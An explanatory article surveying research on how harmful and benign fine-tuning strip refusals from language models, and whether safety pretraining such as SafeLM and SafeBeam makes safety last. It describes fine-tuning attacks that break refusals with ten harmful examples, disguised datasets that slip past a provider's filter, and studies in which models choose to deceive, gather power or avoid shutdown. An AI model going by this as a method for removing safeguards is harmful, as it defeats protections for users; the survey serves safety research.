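# Harmful and benign fine-tuning of safety-pretrained language models

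## What does fine-tuning do to a model's refusals?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. It picks up grammar, facts and programming this way, along with any harmful material in the corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and usually refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning here means further training that adapts the finished model to someone's own purpose, such as a tutoring app or a company's support desk.

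Some developers now use safety pretraining, which starts on safety earlier by filtering, rewriting or annotating the pretraining text. One hope is that the resulting safety will be harder to remove. The baseline for judging this is how easily a model loses refusals it learned only in post-training.

Models learn to refuse in the same way they learn other responses. In supervised fine-tuning, a standard part of post-training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with written refusals and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. Many then train the model on human preferences, which pushes it towards the answers that raters liked better. The supervised step needs little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two assistants that already refused most harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct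 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the "8B" and "7B" give the number of weights in billions). The models answered 6.2% and 7.3% of the harmful requests in the test, respectively. Further training on roughly 10,000 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o's refusals as the target answers, reduced both figures to zero, as did training on only 256 safety examples.

Later fine-tuning runs on the same machinery. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, set out an objective equivalent to

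$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P_{\theta+\delta}(\text{answer}_k\mid\text{prompt}_k)$$

Here θ is the model's starting weights and δ is the change that training makes to them. Each of the *n* examples pairs a target answer with a prompt, which consists of a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and a user message. Training searches for the δ that makes the target answers most probable. No term in the sum rewards the model for keeping its refusals. If the examples contain no harmful requests, the objective does not measure how the model responds to such requests after training.

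### Kinds of data and kinds of access

Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, with no intent to change the model's safety. Researchers usually simulate it with GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, or with the general instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 or so examples, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's, which number about 15,000. Harmful fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with compliant answers, or texts that teach dangerous knowledge.

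Real fine-tuning datasets can mix benign and harmful examples. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests such mixtures by replacing a chosen fraction of the GSM8K examples with unsafe question-and-answer pairs while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The baseline is a run on the mathematics data alone. Because the amount of training is the same, any loss of safety beyond the baseline's comes from the content of the data.

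The other distinction is who runs the training. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, chooses a few settings and gets access to a tuned copy. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, a classifier that scans the uploaded examples so that the provider can reject a dataset with too much flagged content. But in 2023, OpenAI's service accepted all 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, although it let them set only the number of epochs. A better filter would have caught those examples, since a GPT-4 judge gave every one the highest harm score. The same judge flagged none of a second set of ten examples, which contained no harmful content but were written to weaken refusals. Training on these weakened refusals nearly as much. *Open Technical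 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the reliable detection of disguised harmful data as an open problem for such services.

Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can fine-tune it without a provider filtering the data or seeing the run. They choose the data, the settings and when to stop, so any resistance to fine-tuning must come from the weights themselves. Durability is how much of a model's safety remains after a stated amount and kind of fine-tuning. It matters most for open models, but it also matters for models fine-tuned through a provider, because benign data passes the provider's filter.

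### How much fine-tuning is "a little"?

The definition of durability asks for a stated amount, and papers state it in several units. An example is one request with its answer. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The batch size is the number of examples that the training program processes before it changes the weights, and each such change is a step. It follows that

steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size.

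Take 3,900 examples for 5 epochs at batch size 16. The model goes through 19,500 examples in all, and 19,500 ÷ 16 is 1,218.75, or about 1,218 steps. (The exact count depends on how the software treats an incomplete last batch.)

The size of a fine-tuning run can look quite different depending on the unit. Training on 10 examples for five epochs at batch size 10 takes five steps. One epoch over 50,000 examples at batch size 128 uses five thousand times as many examples but takes only about 390 steps. Neither count reflects the length of the examples, so some papers count tokens. A thousand worked solutions contain far more text than a thousand one-line answers. Often only part of that text counts towards the objective. *Can Native Safety Travel?* includes the question in the model's input but computes the loss only on the answer tokens. Two runs with the same number of steps can also differ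 in strength because the learning rate scales the size of each step.

### How researchers score a refusal

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Guo and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))=\text{unsafe}\big]$$

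where 𝓗 is the set of harmful requests, π is the model's response to request *x*, and the bracket counts 1 if the judge calls that response unsafe and 0 otherwise. The name is a little misleading after benign fine-tuning, where nobody has attacked anything, but the measure is the same.

The measured effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends on how responses are scored. The simpler method searches each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as a successful attack. Another method gives the request and response to a second language model with written scoring rules. Qi and colleagues applied both to the same outputs. Their GPT-4 judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and their "harmfulness rate" is the share that scored 5, meaning the response completely fulfilled the request. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on ten harmful examples, phrase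 matching gave a rate of 77.0%, lower than the judge's 88.8%. When it was instead trained for one epoch on Alpaca, a benign dataset, phrase matching gave 44.6%, higher than the judge's 31.8%.

Hand-checked cases show how searching for refusal phrases can misclassify responses. Asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article concluding that no such link exists. The search counted it as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. Another response gave full instructions for a crime, but the search counted it as a refusal because it mentioned that the act was illegal, and "illegal" was on the list. The GPT-4 judge agreed with human raters fairly well when scores were reduced to harmful or not harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 over 400 responses (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

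Phrase matching caused another problem for Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Some of their experiments damaged the model so badly that it produced repetitive or off-topic text, which phrase matching counted as successful attacks because it contained no apology. They relied instead on StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates each response from 0 to 1 by how willingly and how specifically it answers the request. An average score of 0.3 could reflect many vague answers, so it does not mean that the model answered 30% of requests.

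The measured rate of harmful responses also depends on the test requests. After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 16.1% on 330 requests collected by Qi and colleagues, and an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.2% by phrase matching on AdvBench, a public set of 520 requests. Comparing percentages from different papers is therefore risky.

### What Qi and colleagues found in October 2023

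The experiments covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through the company's service, and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had already gone through repeated rounds of safety training on human feedback. Llama received full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The table gives harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
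| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ within a column because each dataset came with its own system prompt, and the prompt alone shifts a model's behaviour somewhat.

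The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general rather than just memorising ten bad answers. They also kept most of their general ability. On MT-Bench, which tests this on a scale of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples.

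The benign results are more surprising because the developer in that scenario isn't trying to weaken the model's refusals. The effect is smaller than with harmful fine-tuning, and much smaller relative to the amount of training. About 390 steps on Alpaca weakened Llama's refusals less than five steps on harmful examples, though this comparison is rough because the learning rates and batch sizes also differed. To imitate a developer who takes no precautions, Qi and colleagues had removed every example that looked safety-related from both instruction sets, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. When they mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples back into the Alpaca run, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was roughly 20% to 22% instead of 31.8%, which is still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

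Longer benign training did not steadily increase harmfulness. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch of Alpaca to 23.0% after five, perhaps because an overfitted model answers everything less well, including harmful requests. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the harmfulness scores of two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, rose or stayed at their raised level over five epochs of Alpaca or Dolly.

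Fraser and colleagues also investigated why fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model more harmful. They kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had generated, then fine-tuned that same model on them. Its harmfulness score ended only slightly above the starting point, far below the result with the original answers. The larger increase apparently requires answers that differ from the model's own, in content or perhaps just in style.

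### Newer models lose refusals too

Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 still have this weakness, although post-training has changed. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned three more recent assistants on Dolly for one epoch using low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small added correction. They then gave the models 150 harmful requests, with no other attempt to bypass refusals. The scores are StrongREJECT averages.

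| Model | Before fine-tuning | After one epoch of Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 |

The "before" column comes from the English-language control in another of the paper's experiments, which used the same requests and classifier. All three scores more than doubled. Llama went from the safest of the three to the least safe, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was no more resistant to the change than the 14-billion-parameter one.

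Guo and colleagues found a much steeper fall with far less data. They fully fine-tuned the models on 100 random Alpaca examples for 25 steps (five epochs at batch size 20). ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would see, because Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%, and most developers would discard a model with that much damage. But Qwen lost under five points on MMLU, and its refusals still collapsed. Low-rank fine-tuning on the same 100 examples didn't raise either model's ASR, so the fine-tuning method matters a great deal. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that low-rank fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful fine-tuning did.

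More refusal training beforehand did not reliably help, even when it had brought the ASR to zero. Guo and colleagues trained versions of Llama and Qwen to that point, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. The versions trained on 256 safety examples ended with an ASR of 85.7% for Llama and 72.4% for Qwen, both worse than the ordinary versions. With 10,000 safety examples, Llama ended at 59.6%, somewhat better than its ordinary version, and Qwen at 67.5%, slightly worse.

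Results from a single fine-tuning run also call for some caution. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. After four epochs of training on Dolly, one model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Every run raised harmfulness over the starting model, so chance doesn't explain the increase, but it could easily explain a gap of a few points between two models.

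### The question for safety pretraining

The damage is surprisingly easy to repair. After the 100-example runs, Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to zero with ten safety examples. They conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harmful content largely intact but disrupts the late computation that turns it into a refusal. If so, post-training has added fairly shallow behaviour on top of what the model learned in pretraining, and a few fine-tuning steps can remove or restore it.

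In 2023, Qi and colleagues called for more research into pretraining models with safety mechanisms that are difficult to remove. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model SafeLM, starts from the premise that post-training does not eliminate unsafe behaviour acquired in pretraining, so it tries to change what the model learns in the first place. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) follows the same test procedure, measuring safety after pretraining, after instruction tuning that includes refusal examples, and after benign fine-tuning on mathematics. A baseline model with ordinary pretraining and the same later training can look perfectly safe at the second measurement. The third measurement is a harder test of whether a model that was exposed to harmful material differently from the start keeps more of its safety when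 someone else trains it further, and for how many steps.

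## Why might safety learned in pretraining last longer?

The argument for durability is that a model picks up harmful behaviour in ordinary pretraining, and post-training makes refusals more likely without removing this behaviour. A little further training can then bring it back. If the corpus had taught safe behaviour all along, there would be less harmful behaviour to bring back, and the model would have learned safe behaviour from billions of tokens instead of a few thousand examples.

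The argument that safety learned in pretraining would last longer assumes that post-training suppresses unsafe behaviour without removing it, and that behaviour learned from more data is harder to train away. There is decent evidence for the first assumption, but weaker evidence for the second.

### Does post-training only cover unsafe behaviour?

The quick repairs by Guo and colleagues suggest that refusal is a shallow behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* cites research finding that post-training often affects little beyond the first few tokens of a response. A fine-tuning run may therefore only need to change how answers begin. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hong and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly alters a model's later layers, the last stages of its computation, rather than its basic representations.

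However, harmful fine-tuning also seems to cover refusals without erasing them, much as refusal training covers harmful answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives equations for how alignment changes during fine-tuning. The equations predict that alignment training leaves a trace even after later fine-tuning has reversed its effect. In the paper's experiments, models regained the lost behaviour faster when they were trained on the alignment data again. This complicates the hope that safety pretraining will last longer, because safety could survive in the weights and still stop controlling what the model does.

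### Feedback during pretraining: Korbak and colleagues

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes early experiments on teaching preferences during pretraining. The models were small even for the time, with 124 million weights, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. An automatic scorer for each task replaced human judgement and graded each sentence or line of code in the training text.

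The experiments compared ordinary next-token prediction with five ways of using those scores. Filtering drops low-scoring documents. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring passages. Two reinforcement learning methods give more weight to high-scoring text, one based on its raw score and the other on how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate. The fifth, conditional training, gave the best balance of clean output and general ability across the three tasks.

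In conditional training, the training program compares each segment's score with a threshold. It puts a "good" token in front of the segment if the score reaches the threshold and a "bad" token if it does not. The model then learns to predict the tagged text in the usual way, with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\ldots)$$

where *x*¹, *x*² and so on are the segments of a document, *c*¹, *c*² and so on are their good or bad tokens, and π is the model's probability for the whole sequence. To generate text, the user starts the model from the good token. The model has still learned what bad text looks like, but it has learned to expect such text after the other token. SafeLM's training later used a related device, a special token that marks unsafe text. Any safety gained this way depends partly on the user supplying the good token.

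On the toxicity task, conditional training cut the average score (the classifier's estimated probability that a sample is toxic) from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues then asked whether feedback had to run throughout. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used feedback only for the remainder. For personal information, the score counts detected items per character, and lower is better:

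| When the model received feedback | Personal-information score |
|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 0.0013 |
| Last half only | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth only | 0.0023 |

Even a tenth of the training budget is large for fine-tuning, since other work the paper cites used between 0.1% and 1.6%. The model trained with feedback throughout was also more resistant to adversarial prompts. On personal information, ten rounds of automated prompt search raised its score to the level that a model with late feedback reached after one round.

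The comparison has two weaknesses. Models that received feedback earlier also received more of it, so the gap could come from the amount rather than the timing. The late models also had to learn the good and bad tokens from scratch, and their scores and general ability dropped for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run.

More importantly, a better score at the end of training doesn't show that the improvement will last. Korbak and colleagues later fine-tuned their models on GLUE, a collection of text-classification tasks, but measured only how well the models did those tasks. They did not check whether fine-tuning made the models produce more toxic text or more personal information. Their paper therefore supports teaching preferences early, but it contains no evidence that the result survives further training.

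### The compression theory

The following year, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a theory of why models revert. It is based on the equivalence between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability *p*, encoding that token takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore compress it well.

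Ji and colleagues treat training as the joint compression of several datasets by one model of limited size. 𝒟₁ is the large pretraining corpus, 𝒟₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, and 𝒟₃ a still smaller fine-tuning set that disturbs the model. Their main theorem says that as 𝒟₃ grows, the model's fit to 𝒟₂ changes roughly *k* times as fast as its fit to 𝒟₁, where *k* = |𝒟₁|/|𝒟₂| and the bars denote the size of a dataset. They also express this as

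$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathcal{D}_1})\ \propto\ |\mathcal{D}_2|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathcal{D}_2})$$

*P*θ is the distribution of text the model produces, and every other *P* is the distribution of text in the named dataset. *D*KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and Δ is the change fine-tuning causes in it. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The larger dataset is like the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force. They call the effect elasticity.

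Suppose the corpus has 10 million documents and the safety data has 1,000, so *k* is 10,000, and suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. If fine-tuning moves the model 0.5 units away from the safety data, it moves the model only about 0.00005 units away from the corpus, so the model loses much of its safety training but keeps nearly everything else it learned.

The prediction for safety pretraining depends on how the developers change the corpus. If they rewrite it so that safe behaviour appears throughout 𝒟₁, a model that reverts to its pretraining because of elasticity will revert to safe behaviour.

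If they instead add 100,000 safety documents to an otherwise ordinary corpus, *k* falls to about 100. The theorem only fixes the ratio between the change in the model's fit to the safety data and the change in its fit to the rest of the corpus. A smaller ratio doesn't mean that the fit to the safety data will change less. According to the final formulas in the proof, the change in fit to 𝒟₂ is proportional to |𝒟₃|/|𝒟₁|, and the size of 𝒟₂ cancels out. The ratio shrinks because the fit to the rest of the corpus changes more, while the fit to the safety data changes as much as before. So the theory supports changing what the model falls back on, but gives very little support to the idea that adding more safety documents makes their effect harder to remove.

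The prediction depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that training compresses all the data jointly, which ignores the order of training. Adding 100 examples to a corpus of millions would barely change the best joint compressor. But in experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples broke Llama's refusals, because those examples came last and were the only data in the batches. The proof also assumes that the datasets are statistically independent and follow the same Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Independence describes harmful fine-tuning poorly, because the new data resembles the harmful part of the corpus and contradicts the safety data. Ji and colleagues name the distribution assumption as their theory's main limitation.

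Their experiments show models reverting. In one set, they saved a model after each third of a fine-tuning dataset, then trained the saved versions on each other's responses. Training a later version back towards an earlier one gave a lower loss than training forwards in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. In another set, also within post-training, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe.

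The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory would suggest. But none of these models was pretrained on a corpus designed for safety, so the experiments don't test whether such a corpus would make a model revert towards safe behaviour.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* comes closer to testing the effect of the amount of safety data. It compares models whose safety data began after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. The model that started at 0% saw the most safety data, but with ordinary text generation, the model that started at 20% was safest after fine-tuning on mathematics. This suggests that the amount of safety data isn't the main factor, although the delayed runs also differed in beginning with a phase of safe text only.

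### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of safety, namely whether a model acting as an AI assistant chooses to deceive people, gather power or avoid being shut down. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, roughly 1% of the text came from synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI takes the aligned (well-behaved) action in one set of documents and the misaligned one in the other. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

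Each test question offered an aligned action and a misaligned one. All the models went through the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations and a round of preference training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the main set of questions, and its second column gives the results without a system prompt.

| Pretraining data about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
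|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned-AI documents in roughly the last tenth | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned-AI documents in a short extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The model trained on aligned-AI documents throughout led the ordinary model by about 36 percentage points before post-training and about 22 after. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, which made the test easier. But on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the share of misaligned choices before post-training fell from 40% to 6%.

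The late-insertion rows offer some support for starting early. Those models scored best before post-training, but their misaligned choices then rose by 18 and 14 points, compared with 4 points for the model that saw the documents throughout. The evidence is thin, since Tice and colleagues did only one run per condition and the prompts before and after post-training differed. After post-training, the short extra stage came within two points of the full treatment with about a tenth of the synthetic data.

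The misaligned-AI row is harder to reconcile with the simple argument. A model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, pretraining can affect the final model by changing how it responds to later training, and not always in the direction one would expect.

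Tice and colleagues also tried longer stories with virtuous AI characters, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. These helped much less than the targeted documents. One explanation they offer is that most of the tokens in a story go to plot and scenery.

They tested further fine-tuning in two ways. The benign test used about 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, far more than most fine-tuning runs. None of the models drifted back towards their behaviour before post-training, including the one pretrained on an ordinary corpus. The benefit of the aligned-AI documents therefore lasted through the test, but the result can't show that it was more durable than what post-training had added. The multiple-choice questions also came from data the models had already seen, which may have made the run unusually gentle.

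The harmful test used low-rank fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves well outside the subject of the examples. This happened in all four of the main models, and no pretraining condition consistently reduced it. The model trained on aligned-AI documents started with a large advantage, but this did not make it meaningfully more resistant.

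### The case against durability

There is also a general reason to doubt that the stage at which a model learned something should matter. In its simplest form, a fine-tuning step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t;B_t)$$

where θₜ is the weights before the step, *B*ₜ the current batch of examples, *L* the loss on that batch and η the learning rate. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step moves the weights the other way. Nothing in this rule depends on which stage of training set a weight, or on how many tokens went into setting it. Full fine-tuning can overwrite any of them. Pretraining can make safety last only by leaving the weights at a point from which the new data's gradients do little damage to refusals.

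Undoing refusal also takes only a small change in behavior. The model can already write fluent answers, so it only has to begin its response differently to start complying. This is true whether it learned to refuse during pretraining or later. But if a model never acquired dangerous knowledge, becoming willing to answer won't give it that knowledge.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how little contrary data it can take. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training that uses documents rather than conversations. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules. After instruction training, they trained it on 8,192 examples of the dispatching task in which following the charter and pursuing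 profit led to the same choice. In later test cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it still recalled the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. The knowledge from midtraining had therefore lasted, but changing a small share of the examples was enough to change how the model acted on it. The drop was smaller in the reverse experiment, where a model midtrained to seek profit went from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46% when the dispatcher chose the charter in 2% of the examples.

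This is only an indirect test of safety pretraining, because the midtraining came after an ordinary pretraining run, the rules were fictional, and the contrary examples taught exactly the choice that the test measured. Safe behaviour that ran through the whole corpus might last longer. But a large advantage in token count does not guarantee that a behaviour will survive.

Results are more encouraging for benign training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two released versions of Qwen3-32B. One had learned its intended behaviour through alignment fine-tuning alone, and the other had gone through midtraining first. When both were trained further on the same generic examples, the behaviour eroded much less in the midtrained version. That version had also had more total training towards the behaviour, so the comparison can't separate the effect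 of the earlier stage from that of the extra data.

The two results are compatible. Fine-tuning on generic examples disturbs a behaviour only as a side effect, so different starting weights can plausibly reduce the damage. Examples that reward the opposite behaviour work against the original one whenever they appear in a batch, so a good starting point may only delay its loss.

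## How much safety survives ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics?

*Safety Pretraining* directly tests whether a different kind of pretraining reduces this side effect. The paper compares several models with 1.7 billion weights that were pretrained on different versions of one corpus, taught to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model with ordinary pretraining answered 38.8% of harmful requests, while SafeLM, the model the paper introduces, answered about 8%. About half of that difference came from changes to the pretraining text. The other half appeared only with a special way of generating answers, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

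### How the developers changed the corpus

The developers started from the corpus behind SmolLM2, a series of small open models. The corpus combines educational web pages with mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. To find the unsafe parts, they had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and give a short reason for each score. The full corpus was too large to score this way, so they used two cheaper scorers: Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the same instructions, and a small text classifier trained on about 10,000 scored examples. Each page received the higher of the two scores.

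Taking the higher score catches more unsafe text, but it also flags harmless pages, because language models can score harmless text too high. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, which the developers also tried, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, apparently because it jokingly described the sun as a massive glowing ball that sends radiation at people who go outside.

Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context and explaining the risks. It used 12 prompts, for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens. In one of the paper's examples, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.

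Pages that scored 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests a safer alternative. To vary the dialogues, the developers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. Llama then turned the dialogues into moral education texts, which present the same lessons in the form of articles or blog posts.

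The last ingredient was the harmfulness tag, a special token that marked the unsafe text kept in the corpus. The developers inserted it at random positions in unsafe passages, and never in safe ones. The tags amounted to 5% of a passage's length, which gave a lower ASR than 3% or 10%. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag serves as a running estimate of whether the text is unsafe. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would put that probability at around 5% inside an unsafe passage and near zero elsewhere.

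SafeLM's tag sits inside the text, so using it takes a separate procedure, whereas a user can put Korbak and colleagues' "good" token at the start.

### How SafeBeam uses the tag

That procedure is SafeBeam, a variant of beam search. Ordinary beam search builds several partial answers, or beams, in parallel. At each step it extends every beam by one token in several ways and keeps the *k* most probable results. SafeBeam adds a look at the tag. Let *y* be the prompt and a partial answer, *t* a possible next token and τ the tag. For each extension, the program computes

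$$s=\log P(y)+\log P(t\mid y),\qquad r=P(\tau\mid y\circ t)$$

where *s* is the log-probability of the extended text *y*∘*t* and *r* is the probability that the tag would come next. The program discards the half of the extensions with the highest *r*. From the rest it keeps the *k* with the highest *s*.

Suppose *k* is 2 and the program is choosing among four extensions (the numbers are invented):

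| Extension | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.030 |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B. SafeBeam discards A and D, so it continues with B and C, even though A was the most likely text.

SafeBeam judges the four extensions relative to each other and always keeps two, even if all four lead towards a harmful answer or all four are harmless. It should therefore help most when there are both safe and unsafe continuations to choose from, as at the start of an answer, when the model could either comply or decline.

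### What happened after fine-tuning

All the models went through nearly the same post-training. The developers combined UltraChat, a set of 200,000 ordinary conversations, with two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. About a tenth of the mixture taught refusals. They included the safety data so that the model with ordinary pretraining would be a strong baseline. Models pretrained with the tag also received some tagged examples, so that they would keep interpreting it correctly.

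The benign fine-tuning was ordinary supervised training on GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in its own experiments. If the batch size was 4, as in the follow-up's instruction tuning, one epoch took nearly 1,900 steps. Guo and colleagues broke the refusals of Llama and Qwen with only 25 steps on Alpaca.

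The developers measured ASR at three points. After post-training and again after GSM8K, they used requests from four public benchmarks: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and TDC. A model fresh from pretraining can't yet follow instructions, so for that stage they rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts and measured how often the model completed them. *Safety Pretraining* gives these results:

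| Model and decoding | After pretraining | After post-training | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

All three figures in the middle column are close to zero, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from them. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the ordinary model answered well over a third of the requests, and the safety-pretrained model, generating text in the usual way, answered nearly a quarter.

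The paper describes the safety-pretrained models as having "only a marginal increase" in ASR after fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7% to 23.0%. The phrase fits the SafeBeam row better, because a rise of 8.3 percentage points is small compared with the ordinary model's 37.2. But even there, the model went from refusing nearly everything to answering one request in twelve. The paper also understates the ordinary model's increase, calling it nearly fourfold when going from 1.6% to 38.8% is about a 24-fold increase.

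Readers have argued online over the phrase. Critics noted that after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate (ASR) returned to 88% of its level before any post-training for the ordinary model, 80% for the safety-pretrained model and 72% with SafeBeam. They argued that the safety-pretrained model ended with a lower ASR mainly because it had started with a lower one. Others pointed out that its ASR rose by fewer points and that it was safer than the ordinary model at every stage.

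Both sides have the numbers right, and the gap between the two models helps to reconcile them. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model was 15.3 points better than the ordinary one after pretraining. Post-training hid this gap by pushing both models close to zero. After GSM8K the gap was 15.8 points. So the advantage from pretraining seems to have survived fine-tuning more or less whole, while most of what post-training had added disappeared from both models. (The comparison is approximate because the first column comes from a different kind of prompt.)

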